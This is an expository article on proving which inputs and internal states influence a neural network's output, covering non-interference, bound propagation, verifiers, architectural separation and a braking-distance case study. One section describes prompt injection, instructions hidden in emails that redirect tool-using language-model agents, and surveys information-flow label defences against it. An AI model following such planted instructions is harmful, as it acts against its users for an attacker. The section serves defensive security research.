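# Static analysis of which inputs and internal states influence a neural network's outputs

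## What it means for an input or state to influence an output

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training procedure sets from examples. People who rely on a network often need to know what its output depends on. An aviation engineer may want to know whether a measurement that should not matter affects a warning system, and a bank may have to show that an applicant's sex does not affect a credit model's output. Testing can only partly answer such questions, because each test covers one combination of input values and there are usually infinitely many. Static analysis derives facts about all runs of a program or network from its description, without testing runs one by one. An analyst can sometimes use it to prove that changing an input never changes the output, or that a few inputs determine the output regardless of the others'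 values.

### Networks, classifiers and policies

In a feedforward network, values pass from an input layer through one or more hidden layers to an output layer, and never backwards. Each unit multiplies the values from the previous layer by its weights, adds the results and a constant called the bias, and applies an activation function to the sum. Verification research usually uses the ReLU (rectified linear unit), ReLU(z) = max(0, z). A ReLU is active when it passes z on and inactive when it outputs 0. The network computes a linear function as long as no ReLU switches between active and inactive, so the difficulty in analysing it comes from the switching.

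A classifier computes one score per class and chooses the class with the highest score. An input may therefore influence the scores, even substantially, without influencing the choice of class.

A neural policy maps the observed state of a system to an action. One standard test case is ACAS Xu, a family of 45 networks that issue turn advisories to aircraft to prevent collisions. Each network has five inputs that describe the state of the aircraft, 300 ReLU units in six layers, and five outputs, the lowest of which determines the advisory (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). A policy runs repeatedly, and each action changes the state that becomes the next input. Some networks also carry memory values from one step to the next. An analysis can treat a memory value or the output of a hidden unit as an extra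 input to the part of the network that comes after it, so everything below applies to internal states as well.

### A path to the output is not yet influence

The cheapest thing to check is structural dependence: does a path with non-zero weights lead from the input to the output? If there is no such path, the input cannot matter. The converse fails, and a network with two inputs and two hidden units is enough to see why:

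f(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x2)

In the network f = ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x2), the input x2 reaches the output along two paths. If both inputs lie between 0 and 1, then x1 + x2 and x2 are never negative, so both ReLUs pass their inputs through unchanged. The output is then (x1 + x2) − x2 = x1, and x2 has no effect on it. If both inputs can range from −1 to 1, x2 can affect the output. For example, when x1 = 0.5, the output is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 for x2 = 0.5, but 0.3 − 0 = 0.3 for x2 = −0.2.

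Any claim about influence thus needs an input region, the set of inputs over which the claim holds. An input influences an output over a region if changing that input alone, somewhere in the region, changes the output. In the example, x2 has no influence over [0,1] × [0,1] but does have influence over [−1,1] × [−1,1]. A proof for the smaller region doesn't cover inputs outside it, so it is of little use if x2 comes from a sensor that can drift below zero.

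Two different questions follow from the definition. The global one is whether a given input can ever change the output, anywhere in the region. The local one starts from a single case and its decision, and asks which inputs suffice to fix that decision. A sufficient set is a set of inputs that, held at their present values, fixes the decision whatever the other inputs do in the region. (The literature says "abductive explanation".)

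We can turn the example into a classifier that raises an alarm when f is at least 0.4, with both inputs between −1 and 1. At x1 = −0.5 and x2 = −0.7, the output is 0, so there is no alarm. With x1 fixed at −0.5, f never exceeds 0 for any x2, so x1 alone is a sufficient set. With x2 fixed at −0.7, f never exceeds 0.3 for any x1, so x2 alone is also sufficient. The decision therefore has two separate sufficient sets, and neither can be called *the* reason for it. At x1 = x2 = 0.5, the alarm sounds, and neither input alone is sufficient, because lowering either x2 to −0.2 or x1 to 0 stops the alarm.

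A sufficient set is minimal if removing any one member would make it insufficient, and minimum if no sufficient set is smaller. In a large network, a minimal set may be much bigger than a minimum one. The local and global questions are linked because an input has no influence on the decision over a region exactly when all the other inputs together form a sufficient set for every case in the region.

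### Secrets, and why one run is not enough

Computer security met the same problem decades ago, in the form of secrets that must not leak. Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, introduced the property that the field still uses, non-interference. SRI, the research institute where the theory arose, sums it up for security domains: one does not interfere with another if nothing done in the first can influence what the second later observes. For a network N, let P be the set of permitted inputs and R the input region. Non-interference then reads:

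for all x, x′ in R: if xᵢ = x′ᵢ for every i in P, then N(x) = N(x′)

Apart from the restriction to a region, this is the formula that Wurm (2026) uses for networks in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*. When P contains every input but one, the formula is violated exactly when the remaining input influences the output. Urban (2025), in *Static Analyses for the Properties, Programs, and People of Tomorrow*, reaches the same condition starting from ordinary software. Her general definition of when a program uses an input also covers random behaviour and runs that never finish. Neural networks are deterministic and always finish, so for them the definition reduces to a statement about two runs.

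If R is a box, with an independent range for each input, then inputs that have no influence individually also have none as a group, because they can be changed one at a time without leaving the box. This argument fails if R ties inputs together, for example by requiring x2 to equal x3, and the analyst then has to check the influence of the group as a whole.

The definition needs both runs. Software Foundations' *Noninterference*, a chapter of an online textbook of computer-checked proofs, tries a definition based on a single run: the public output must never equal the secret. That definition accepts a function that returns the secret plus one, even though anyone can subtract one to recover the secret. It also rejects a harmless function whose output sometimes equals the secret by chance. Another example in the chapter resembles the cancelling paths in f. A function returns s × p when the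 secret s is 1, and p otherwise, so it always returns p even though its code mentions s twice.

Influence in this sense is causal. Tschantz, Datta and colleagues (2014) proved in *A Methodology for Information Flow Experiments* that a system has interference if and only if the secret input can have a causal effect on the public output while the other inputs remain fixed. Because the other inputs are fixed, a credit model that satisfies non-interference for sex may still treat men and women differently through occupation or income.

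Most verification tools check what can happen in one run of a program, but non-interference is a property of two runs. *Secure information flow by self-composition* (Barthe, D'Argenio and Rezk, 2011; conference version 2004) composes a program with a renamed copy of itself, so that a question about two runs of the program becomes a question about one run of the pair. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (Athavale, Bartocci et al., 2024) does this for neural networks by duplicating the network's graph. In this two-copy encoding, the analyst sets the inputs that must agree equal across the copies, leaves the others free, and compares the outputs.

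For the example function the doubled network has three inputs, x1, x2 and x2′, and one output:

g = f(x1, x2) − f(x1, x2′)

If g is always 0, then x2 has no influence. This is the case for inputs from 0 to 1, where g = x1 − x1 = 0. For inputs from −1 to 1, a tool could return the counterexample x1 = 0.5, x2 = 0.5 and x2′ = −0.2, which gives g = 0.2. The counterexample is easy to check by running the original network once with x2 and once with x2′ and comparing the outputs.

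The encoding doubles the size of the problem, and the region is often the whole input space instead of the neighbourhood of one case. *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* (2023) reports that these difficulties kept tools in 2017 from verifying global robustness, which requires that any two nearby inputs receive the same class, but that newer approaches had made global checks feasible by 2023.

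Exact non-interference is also a harsh standard for trained models, and Wurm calls it the wrong specification for them. If the secret correlates with anything in the training data, the network will fail the test, typically by a margin far too small to matter. An analysis can instead allow small differences between outputs, or compare classes rather than scores. Comparing classes causes a problem at the boundary between two classes, where a tiny change flips the answer. For global robustness, Athavale and colleagues address this by counting a pair of inputs as a violation only if the network assigns a high probability to its answer for at least one of them.

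### Computing with sets: intervals and linear bounds

Abstract interpretation can prove a statement about infinitely many inputs by computing with sets that are guaranteed to contain every value that can actually occur. It replaces each operation in the network with an "abstract transformer", which *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (2026) describes as a version of the operation that works on sets and whose result contains all true outputs.

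Urban illustrates the idea with a shopping bill. Four items cost €9.95, €35.85, €27.95 and €4.85, for a total of €78.60. Rounding each price up to the next ten gives an estimate of €90 with little effort. A shopper with €100 can rely on this estimate to know they have enough. A shopper with €80 also has enough, but the estimate exceeds €80 and so raises a false alarm. The method is sound because it never certifies something false, but it is not complete because it fails to certify some things that are true.

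The simplest sets are intervals. In the example function with x1 = 0.5 and x2 anywhere from 0 to 1, the sum x1 + x2 lies in [0.5, 1.5], and the first ReLU leaves that interval unchanged. The second ReLU gives [0, 1]. Subtracting the second interval from the first gives a lower bound of 0.5 − 1 = −0.5 and an upper bound of 1.5 − 0 = 1.5, although the true output is always 0.5. Either bound would require x2 to be both 0 and 1 in the same run, but interval arithmetic does not account for both terms using the same x2. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) describes this weakness, usually called the dependency problem. An analyst using only intervals could not rule out an influence of x2 on the output, even though x2 has none here.

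Carrying formulas along with the numbers solves this problem. With x1 fixed at 0.5, the first unit holds 0.5 + x2 and the second holds x2. Both ReLUs are active throughout the region, so they leave the formulas unchanged. The x2 terms then cancel in the subtraction, (0.5 + x2) − x2 = 0.5, which proves that the output does not depend on x2. If x1 is left free, the same steps give x1, so the proof covers all of [0,1] × [0,1].

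Formulas of this kind survive a ReLU only if the ReLU is active or inactive over the entire region. Otherwise it is undecided, and no single linear formula describes it. The standard remedy is to enclose it between two lines. If the value z entering the ReLU ranges from a to b, with a below 0 and b above, then

ReLU(z) ≤ b(z − a)/(b − a)

because the right-hand side is the straight line from the point (a, 0) to the point (b, b), and the bent graph of the ReLU never rises above it. Underneath, either 0 or z itself will serve as a lower bound.

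If x1 is again fixed at 0.5 and x2 ranges from −1 to 1, each ReLU can be either active or inactive. The first ReLU's output lies between x2 + 0.5 and 0.75x2 + 0.75, and the second's lies between 0 and 0.5x2 + 0.5. Subtracting the second's upper bound from the first's lower bound gives f ≥ 0.5x2, so f ≥ −0.5. Subtracting the second's lower bound from the first's upper bound gives f ≤ 0.75x2 + 0.75, so f ≤ 1.5. The resulting range, [−0.5, 1.5], is tighter than the [−1, 1.5] that plain intervals give, but still wider than the true range, [0, 0.5].

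A wide bound on the output means only that the analysis could not rule out influence from x2. Bounds of this kind can prove that x2 has no influence, but proving that it does requires two actual inputs that differ only in x2 and produce different outputs.

In a network of several layers, the choice of sets can decide whether a proof succeeds. Urban (2024), in *Static Analysis for Machine Learning*, analyzes a small classifier with two inputs between 0 and 1. Intervals give ranges of [0, 10] and [−4, 4] for its two class scores, which overlap and so don't establish which class wins. Linear expressions give [2, 8] and [−1, 1], which prove that the first class always wins. Urban then adds a layer after an undecided ReLU. Linear expressions now give overlapping ranges of [−1, 4] and [0, 1], because the method replaces the undecided ReLU with a new symbol and loses its connection to the inputs.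 Upper and lower linear bounds keep that connection and give [2, 5] and [0, 1], which again prove that the first class always wins.

### Verifiers, exact and incomplete

A verifier takes a network, an input region and a property, and either proves the property, finds a counterexample, or stops without a result. An incomplete verifier computes bounds such as those above and returns "unknown" if they are too loose. An exact verifier continues until it proves the property or finds a counterexample.

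One way to proceed is to split the problem into cases. With x1 = 0.5, three cases cover the range of x2 from −1 to 1. If x2 ≥ 0, both ReLUs are active and f = 0.5. If x2 lies between −0.5 and 0, only the first is active and f = x2 + 0.5. If x2 ≤ −0.5, neither is active and f = 0. An activation pattern records which ReLUs are active, inactive or undecided. Each case has a single pattern with no ReLU undecided, so the network is linear there and easy to solve exactly. Together, the three cases give the true range of f, [0, 0.5]. Practical tools use branch and bound, which computes bounds first and splits into cases only where the bounds don't settle the question.

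The alternative is to translate the network into a logical formula or a system of constraints and give that to a general solver. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) gives an exact encoding whose size grows only in proportion to the number of units and connections. Searching for a solution is the slow part, because n undecided ReLUs allow up to 2ⁿ activation patterns, and no known method is fast on every network. The developers of PyRAT, a verifier from the French research centre CEA-List, say it is complete for ReLU networks, meaning that it always reaches a true or false answer "given enough time" (quoted in Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025).

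The 2026 edition of that competition gives some idea of how much verification tools can settle in limited time. Its regular track had 3,373 problems, each with a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, which combines linear bounds on graphics processors with branch and bound, settled 3,164 of them. Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University, a co-author of the competition's results paper, entered a deliberately minimal tool, SuperSimple, which looks for a counterexample, computes linear bounds, and then stops. It settled 1,551. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since Ladner and colleagues count SuperSimple on 17 benchmarks and the winner on 24. SuperSimple found 1,007 counterexamples to the winner's 1,182, but only 544 proofs to the winner's 1,982. Violations are often easy to find, but showing that an input has no influence requires a proof, and most of the gap between the two tools is in proofs.

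The largest network in the competition had 138 million parameters, but the properties for it concerned changes to the pixels of particular images, a much smaller region of inputs than a global question covers. The two vision transformers had fewer than 80,000 parameters each because their proposers made them shallow and narrow to keep the problem manageable.

Version 2.0 of the competition's specification language, new in 2026, lets analysts specify properties that involve several applications of the same network. The older language did not support this, so to check a property of a pair of runs, an analyst had to manually build a network containing two copies of the original.

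Even a sound verification method may not guarantee how a running system behaves, for two practical reasons. First, many verification algorithms assume exact real numbers, while a deployed network computes with rounding. Ladner and colleagues note that the numerical details of execution can determine whether a counterexample very close to the edge of a property is valid, and the competition now fixes the exact software version to make such cases at least reproducible. Second, verifiers themselves have bugs. The organisers recorded 94 incorrect results or missing counterexamples for NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and one for the winner. In the long term, they aim to require every claimed proof to be in a form that an independent program can check.

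### Scores that estimate influence

Most people who ask what a network's output depends on use attribution scores instead, which give each input a number for its importance. The gradient measures how fast the output changes as an input moves slightly. LIME fits a simple model to the network's outputs on random variations of one case, and SHAP estimates an input's average contribution over many combinations of the others. All three take little computation and apply to networks far too large for a verifier, but none gives a guarantee over a region. In the example function, the gradient in x2 is 0 at (0.5, 0.5) and 1 at (0.5, −0.2), so a zero gradient at one point doesn't rule out influence elsewhere in the region. A non-zero gradient does show that the input matters near the point where it is measured. The scores can also be unstable. In a four-pixel example from Urban, the gradients are 4,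 6, 5 and 5, and darkening every pixel by a quarter of the brightness scale changes them to 1, 5, 3 and 4. LIME and SHAP use more than a single point, but they rely on samples and averages, so they miss any influence confined to a part of the region that no sample reaches.

### Why a network is harder to read than a program

Analyses of ordinary software rely heavily on how people write it. A program has named variables, explicit branches and functions with limited tasks, and a quantity that doesn't affect a result usually doesn't appear in the lines that compute that result. Urban prints a small network with six inputs as a program, and it has little of this structure. Each of the first three lines adds up all six inputs, with weights such as 0.120875 and −2.103565, and each later line combines the results of the previous three. A taint analysis, which marks every value computed from a given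 input, would mark the entire program after one layer, whichever input it started from. The only branches are the 12 ReLUs, which have no names or stated purposes and allow up to 4,096 activation patterns.

When an input to such a network has no influence, the reason is rarely a missing path and usually that contributions cancel, a ReLU never becomes active in the region, or a score never moves far enough to change the class. An analysis must therefore track quantities with some precision, whereas an analysis of a program can often follow variable names. Feedforward networks do have advantages, since they contain no loops and piecewise linear ones have finitely many activation patterns. *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* suggests that recent progress on global properties may have come because networks appear not to realise all the patterns that are combinatorially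 possible, which leaves branch and bound with far fewer cases to work through.

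## Models with separated parts: influence ruled out by architecture

The static analysis that needs the least compute checks only structural dependence. It treats the computation as a graph, with an arrow from each value to every value computed from it, and follows the arrows forward from each input. If no path leads from an input to an output, that input cannot influence that output in any input region.

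### Following the arrows

People who compute derivatives by machine have automated this step for decades. The Jacobian of a function is the table of its partial derivatives, with a row for each output and a column for each input. Large Jacobians often consist mostly of zeros, and locating the zeros first makes the rest much faster to compute. *Sparser, Better, Faster, Stronger* (Hill and Dalle, 2025) describes a tool that locates them by attaching a set of input numbers to every value. Input j starts with the set {j}. When an operation combines two values, the result receives the union of their sets, leaving out the set of any argument that the operation doesn't depend on. An output's final set lists the inputs that can reach it. On a chemical-reaction model with 73,728 inputs and as many outputs, the tool identified 99.99% of the Jacobian's entries as zero in about a quarter of a second.

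For the earlier example, f = ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x2), the first unit gets {1, 2}, the second gets {2}, and the output gets {1, 2}. The output's set includes x2 even when both inputs lie between 0 and 1 and its two contributions cancel, because the sets record only which inputs are involved, not how much each contributes. Hill and Dalle accept these false positives because an entry wrongly marked as possibly non-zero only adds computing time, whereas a missed one would corrupt the derivatives. For the same reason, the version of their tool that covers all inputs at once stops with an error at an ordinary if-statement, since following one branch could miss a dependence in the other.

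A second version also tracks the actual values, so it can drop the argument of an inactive ReLU. At x1 = −0.5 and x2 = −0.7, both ReLUs are inactive and the output's set is empty, but this result covers only that point, not a whole region.

When a function rounds, an input can influence the output even though the derivative is zero almost everywhere. Hill and Dalle give rounding an empty set because of that zero derivative, but moving an input from 0.4 to 0.6 changes its rounded value from 0 to 1. An analyst who uses a sparsity tool to study influence has to change that rule first, or the analysis will be unsound for any network that rounds.

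Dense layers are the bigger problem, and they also defeat taint analysis. Each unit in a dense layer takes a weighted sum of all the values in the previous layer. Training rarely leaves a weight at exactly zero, so each unit's set of possible influences becomes {1, 2, …, n}, and later layers only form unions of these full sets. Reachability can rule out influence only where connections are missing, and a designer who wants a guarantee can leave them out on purpose.

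### One module per security domain

Tiwari, Gururangan and colleagues (2023) use architecture to rule out influence from training data in *Information Flow Control in Machine Learning through Modular Model Architecture*. Their example is a company that wants to train a code-completion model on its own repositories, although each engineer may read only some of them. A model trained on everything could reveal code to engineers who lack access to it, and a model trained only on public code would be worse at completing the company's code. The relevant inputs are the training documents, so the function under analysis includes both training the model and producing its answer.

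The training data D consists of m security domains, d₁ to dₘ, and a user's access policy a lists the domains that the user may read. Non-interference then requires, for every query x:

for all D, D′: if dⱼ = d′ⱼ for every j in a, then M_D(a, x) = M_D′(a, x)

Here M_D is the model trained on D, and its output is a probability distribution over texts. If someone replaced all the forbidden repositories and retrained the model, every probability shown to this user would have to stay the same. The architecture can guarantee this, but testing cannot, because nobody could retrain the model on every possible repository.

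The developers start from a language model trained on public data and freeze its weights. For each domain, they add a small set of layers, called an adapter or "expert", and train it only on that domain's data. For each query, a gating function picks the k most relevant experts among those the user may access (three by default). The system combines their outputs, giving more weight to experts that predicted the preceding text well. Data from domain j can reach the answer only through expert j, so it cannot reach the answer if the system never uses that expert.

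The gating function needs as much care as the experts. Mixture-of-experts models, which also send each input to a few of many modules, usually learn the selection from all the training data. Forbidden data could then affect which permitted experts the model uses. Tiwari and colleagues offer three replacements:

- If the user names the domain of the query, the system looks up how well each permitted expert predicted sample text from that domain.
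- Otherwise, it can turn the start of the query into a vector and compare it with a stored vector for each permitted domain.
- To save time with very many domains, it can first sort the domains into clusters and search only the nearest cluster.

Tiwari and colleagues present all three as satisfying non-interference, but forbidden data can still affect the clustering method's answers. The method recomputes each cluster's centre from permitted domains only, but it first assigns domains to clusters using the vectors of all domains, including forbidden ones. Suppose the vectors are points on a line, with permitted domains at 0, 5 and 9, a forbidden one at 9, and two clusters. The tightest grouping puts the domain at 0 by itself, so a query at 1 reaches only that expert. If the forbidden domain moves to 20, it gets its own cluster and the three permitted domains share the other. The same query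 now also reaches the expert at 5, and the answer can change. Following the arrows from the forbidden data reveals this path. The pairwise comparison has no such path and causes no noticeable delay with up to tens of thousands of domains, so most users could avoid clustering.

Even a perfect separation only blocks influence from forbidden domains, so it does not protect a fact that also appears in a permitted one. If an engineer copies forbidden code into a permitted repository, for example, the definition allows the model to reproduce it.

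The researchers tested the design on GPT-2 and OPT, which are small by current standards, using 50 Reddit forums and 79 code repositories to represent security domains. They measured perplexity, which falls as a model assigns higher probability to the real text. Compared with the public-data model, perplexity on forum text was 11.5% lower for users with access to one forum, about 38% lower for users with access to all 50, and 48% lower for an unprotected model fine-tuned on everything. On code, the reduction was 44–62% for the separated model with full access, depending on the programming language, and roughly 75% for the unprotected model. Separation therefore kept most of the benefit of the private data but lost a noticeable part of it.

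Answers took at most 1.9% longer, but only because the three selected experts ran at the same time on three graphics processors, each using up to 13% more memory than the baseline. This setup needs about three times the hardware. Merging the experts' weights into one module avoids the extra hardware but reduces the improvement on forum text from 38% to 29%.

### Three tokens and a mask

Transformers, the networks behind most language models, process text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and each layer keeps a separate vector for every position. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sightline* that attention is the only operation in a standard transformer that moves information between positions. At each position, attention forms a weighted average of vectors from other positions. In a model that generates text, a causal mask sets the weights on later positions to zero.

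With three tokens, the index sets after the first layer are {1} for position 1, {1, 2} for position 2, and {1, 2, 3} for position 3. In the second layer, position 1 again reads only itself and keeps {1}. Position 2 reads positions 1 and 2, whose sets combine to {1, 2}. More layers leave the sets unchanged, so token 3 cannot affect the outputs at positions 1 and 2 at any depth, for any weights and any text.

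The proof depends on whether the program applies the mask before or after softmax, the function that turns attention scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Suppose position 2 gives tokens 1 and 2 a score of 0 each. If the program removes token 3 before softmax, both weights are 1/2. If it computes all three weights and then erases the third, the other two are 1/3 each when token 3 scores 0, but 1/4 each when it scores 0.69. Token 3 then affects position 2 through the normalisation, even though position 2 never receives its content.

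Some mixture-of-experts layers open a similar path. The usual diagram, which has no arrows between tokens, is accurate for token-choice routing. *Improving MoE Compute Efficiency by Composing Weight and Data Sparsity* (2026) explains that each token in this scheme selects its experts using only its own representation. In expert-choice routing, each expert selects the tokens with the highest scores, so one token can affect whether another is processed. For example, if an expert has room for two tokens and the scores are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, it processes tokens 1 and 2. If a different third token scores 0.9, the expert processes tokens 1 and 3 and skips token 2, so a later token has changed token 2's output.

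Models learn to use this path when training allows it. *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts* (2024) calculates that the routing choices of a model with nine such layers could carry more than 50 bits per token about later tokens. In an experiment with a 2-billion-parameter model, selecting among only 512 tokens at a time made the training loss fall abnormally, and shuffling the tokens before selection removed the effect. The lower loss doesn't help when the model generates text, because the later tokens don't exist yet.

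Selecting among tokens from different sequences preserves causal order within each sequence, but makes the output depend on the other sequences in the batch. *Expert Threshold Routing for Autoregressive Language Modeling* (2026) notes that this is a privacy risk when several customers share a system. It instead compares each token's score with a stored threshold, so that the decision at inference depends on no other token. *Mixture-of-Depths* (2024) trains a small predictor to estimate, from the token alone, whether it would have been selected.

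### Labels around an opaque model

The causal mask prevents later tokens from influencing earlier ones, but the answer comes after the whole prompt, so every prompt token can influence it. This is a serious limitation for agents, which are systems where a language model reads emails or web pages and calls tools such as a payment service. An attacker can hide instructions in an email, which is called prompt injection.

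One defence attaches labels to data, such as trusted or untrusted and public or confidential, and checks them before each tool call. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) treats the language model as a single opaque operation. The model's reply receives the most restrictive combination of all the labels in its context, and later tool calls inherit them. A single untrusted email therefore makes everything the model writes afterwards untrusted. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), one can currently only assume that the output carries the union of the input labels.

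The rule is sound and, for a single call, not very imprecise. Across real programs from 2,103 families of code repositories, Xu and colleagues found that only 12–14% of the pieces of data inserted into prompts left no visible trace in the output. Imprecision builds up over many steps because each reply joins the context of the next. In tests by Costa and colleagues with GPT-4o, policy checks stopped every prompt injection in the benchmark that violated the policies, but they also stopped much legitimate work. The table shows the share of tasks completed when there was no attack. FIDES, Costa and colleagues' own agent, tries to keep restrictive labels out of the context.

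| Tasks | Basic agent, no checks | Basic agent, with checks | FIDES, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

FIDES stores restricted data in variables and shows the model only their names. To forward three emails, the model can pass the variable to the messaging tool without reading its contents, so the model's context stays trusted. If the next step depends on the contents, a second, isolated model can read them and return a value of a limited type, such as a yes or no on whether an email asks for a meeting. A policy may then accept that one bit of untrusted influence as a deliberate exception to non-interference that is small and measurable.

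The general guarantee is also weaker than non-interference. Costa and colleagues prove explicit secrecy, which covers data copied into a tool call but not what an observer can infer from the choice of call. For example, an agent that books an oncologist after reading a confidential diagnosis reveals something about the diagnosis even if it copies none of the text. Costa and colleagues consider full non-interference too restrictive because it would essentially forbid publicly visible actions after any confidential read. *SPA* (2026) addresses leaks through the choice of call by analysing an agent's plan before executing it. Each step inside a branch inherits the label of the data that the branch depends on, and the verifier rejects the plan if a tool's policy forbids that label.

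Another approach removes unnecessary labels. *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models* (Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that first generates an answer from all the documents, then checks how probable that answer remains without the documents carrying the more restrictive labels. If it remains probable enough, the system runs the model again on the reduced context and returns the new answer with the less restrictive label. The probability check is only a heuristic, but the second run never receives the removed documents, so even a malicious document among them cannot alter the text of the new answer.

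The removed documents still have a narrow influence, because they helped decide whether the system would issue the less restrictive label. The method also needs extra model calls. It needs few when there are only two labels, but in the worst case the number grows exponentially with the number of documents. On questions about news articles, a 7-billion-parameter model found the better label in 57% of the cases where one existed. In 23% of the cases where it relaxed a label, it had dropped a document that the answer needed, which can make the new answer worse but not less secure.

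Other researchers look inside the model and try to measure which parts of the prompt matter. *GIF* (Štorek, Holzer and colleagues, 2026) slightly disturbs the numbers that represent a stretch of text and bounds how much the next token reveals about the disturbance. In a hiring example, it estimates 82 bits of flow from an injected instruction and 27 from the employer's criteria. A computer-checked proof shows that the bound holds in the limit of small disturbances around one prompt. Replacing a word is a larger change, so the proof doesn't cover it, and the tool estimates the bound by random sampling. Xu and colleagues show that such measures shrink towards zero when the model is nearly certain of its answer, even if the text being measured determined that answer.

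Their own tool, Sightline, reads the attention weights. They prove that, to first order, text can affect the output only along a path of attention. But attention gives every permitted token at least a little weight, so the theorem alone rarely rules out influence. Sightline therefore learns from labelled examples which patterns of attention indicate real use, and sets its threshold so that it misses only a chosen share of true flows. With that share at 1%, it removed 43.9–65.6% of the unnecessary labels and missed about 1% of the necessary ones. The error rate is an average, and it holds only if new calls resemble those used for calibration. No attack succeeded in the researchers' agent test, but an attacker can write text unlike the calibration data.

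## A runway-overrun warning network: can altitude alone change the warning?

In a dense network, every input has a path to every output, so tracing connections can't rule out any input's influence. To show that an input has no influence, an analyst has to reason about the values the network computes. Caterina Urban, a computer scientist at the French research institute Inria, does this for a small network that determines whether an aircraft can stop on the runway ahead. The question came out of a collaboration with Airbus, but Urban's talk *(Hyper)Safety Certification of Neural Network Surrogates for Aircraft Braking Distance Estimation* presents the network as a toy example.

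The network is a surrogate, a cheap approximation of a slower calculation. Its six inputs are weight, temperature, altitude, speed, wind and runway slope, each scaled to lie between −1 and 1. They feed four hidden layers of three ReLUs. If h1, h2 and h3 are the values in the last hidden layer, the network's estimate of the braking distance is

d = 2.278012·h1 − 0.180652·h2 + 16.663048·h3

The runway length is 1,864, presumably in metres. The score for "land" is 1,864 − d and the score for "go around" (abandon the landing and climb away) is d − 1,864, so the network advises a go-around when d exceeds 1,864. Changing the altitude alone, with the other five inputs fixed, must never change this advice. Urban calls this property global prediction stability.

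### From unused data to a stable warning

The property descends from work on ordinary programs that ignore data by mistake. Urban and Müller (2018), in *An Abstract Interpretation Framework for Input Data Usage*, cite an influential 2010 economics paper on public debt, in which a programming error left out some of the data. They wanted a tool that finds such errors, so they needed an exact definition of an unused input. An input i is unused if the following holds:

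for every run, and every other value v of i, there is a run that starts with i = v and the same other inputs, and has the same outcome

The words "there is a run" allow for randomness. A program that ignores its input and tosses a coin can print heads in one run and tails in the next, so a definition that required equal outcomes from every pair of runs would wrongly count the input as used. Running forever also counts as an outcome, so an input that affects only whether the program stops is used.

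Neither complication arises in a neural network, so the definition reduces to the statement about two runs given earlier, here with altitude as the tested input:

for all x, x′ in R: if x and x′ differ at most in altitude, then class(x) = class(x′)

This requirement is non-interference where every input except altitude may affect the output, and the output is the class. It could not be met if it compared distances instead of classes, because d is calculated partly from altitude.

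The simpler form also makes approximation safer. Under the general definition, an analysis that includes impossible runs can make a used input look unused. Urban and Müller show this with a faulty program that decides whether a student has passed. A student who passes mathematics always passes overall, and one who fails it may pass or fail, depending on a bonus. If the analysis adds the impossible run in which a student passes mathematics but fails overall, both outcomes seem possible whatever the mathematics result, so that result seems not to matter. They avoid this error by grouping runs by outcome before they approximate. In the formula for networks, the error cannot occur because extra runs can only add violations. Grouping by outcome is still useful, because it turns a question about pairs of runs into a comparison of sets.

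### Dropping altitude and looking for an overlap

One way to test for altitude's influence is to collect all inputs for which the network outputs "land" in one set and all those for which it outputs "go around" in another, then delete the altitude from every input. This leaves combinations of five numbers. If some combination appears in both sets, the same aircraft on the same runway gets different advice at different altitudes; otherwise, altitude has no influence. Urban, Christakis and colleagues (2019) prove this equivalence in *Perfectly Parallel Fairness Certification of Neural Networks*. They built the test into a tool called Libra, originally to check protected attributes such as age. The test needs only one copy of the network, but it has to compute whole sets of inputs, whereas the two-copy encoding searches for a single pair.

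One way to find the sets is to work backwards from the output. The analysis starts with the condition for a class, such as d < 1,864, and replaces each value with the formula that produced it. Each ReLU splits the calculation into an active and an inactive case. For each class, the runway network produces 8 cases after one layer, then 64, 512 and 4,096. A computer can manage 4,096 cases, but a network with 20 ReLUs has more than a million.

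No input produces most of these cases, so checking them is wasted effort. Within a small part of the input region, most ReLUs are always active or always inactive, and a quick forward pass with intervals or linear bounds can often determine which.

### Boxes forward, classes backward

Libra therefore cuts the input region into boxes before it works backwards. Two settings limit the computation. U is the maximum number of undecided ReLUs allowed in the backward pass, and L is the minimum side length of a box.

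1. Start with the whole input region as a single box.
2. Run the box forward with sets of values, and record which ReLUs are active, inactive or undecided.
3. If only one class is possible, accept the box. No input can change the class there, so altitude cannot.
4. If both classes are possible and at most U ReLUs are undecided, keep the box for the backward pass. Group it with boxes that have the same activation pattern, or a pattern that covers its own.
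5. If more than U ReLUs are undecided, halve the box along one of the inputs *not* under test and return to step 2 with each half. If the box has already reached the size limit L, set it aside as unanalysed.
6. For each group, work backwards from each class, following both cases only at the undecided ReLUs.
7. For each box in the group, keep the part of each resulting set that lies inside the box, drop the tested input, and look for an overlap. If there is none, the box is certified. Otherwise, report the overlap as an alarm.

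Urban and colleagues demonstrate the steps on a constructed credit network with four ReLUs and two inputs between 0 and 1, the amount requested and the applicant's age. They test the influence of age, allowing at most two undecided ReLUs per box (U = 2) and a minimum box width of 0.25 (L = 0.25). All four ReLUs are undecided over the whole region, so the analysis halves the range of amounts. For amounts up to 0.5, three ReLUs are always active, and the box can go to the backward pass. The other half still has four undecided ReLUs, so the analysis halves it again. The lower part, from 0.5 to 0.75, has two undecided ReLUs and can also go to the backward pass. The upper part has more than two but is already at the minimum width, so the analysis sets it aside.

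The two remaining boxes share one backward pass, because the pattern with two active ReLUs covers the pattern with three. The pass certifies amounts up to 0.5. It finds that age can change the decision for amounts from 0.54 to 0.75, which make up 21% of the input region. The analysis gives no information about amounts above 0.75.

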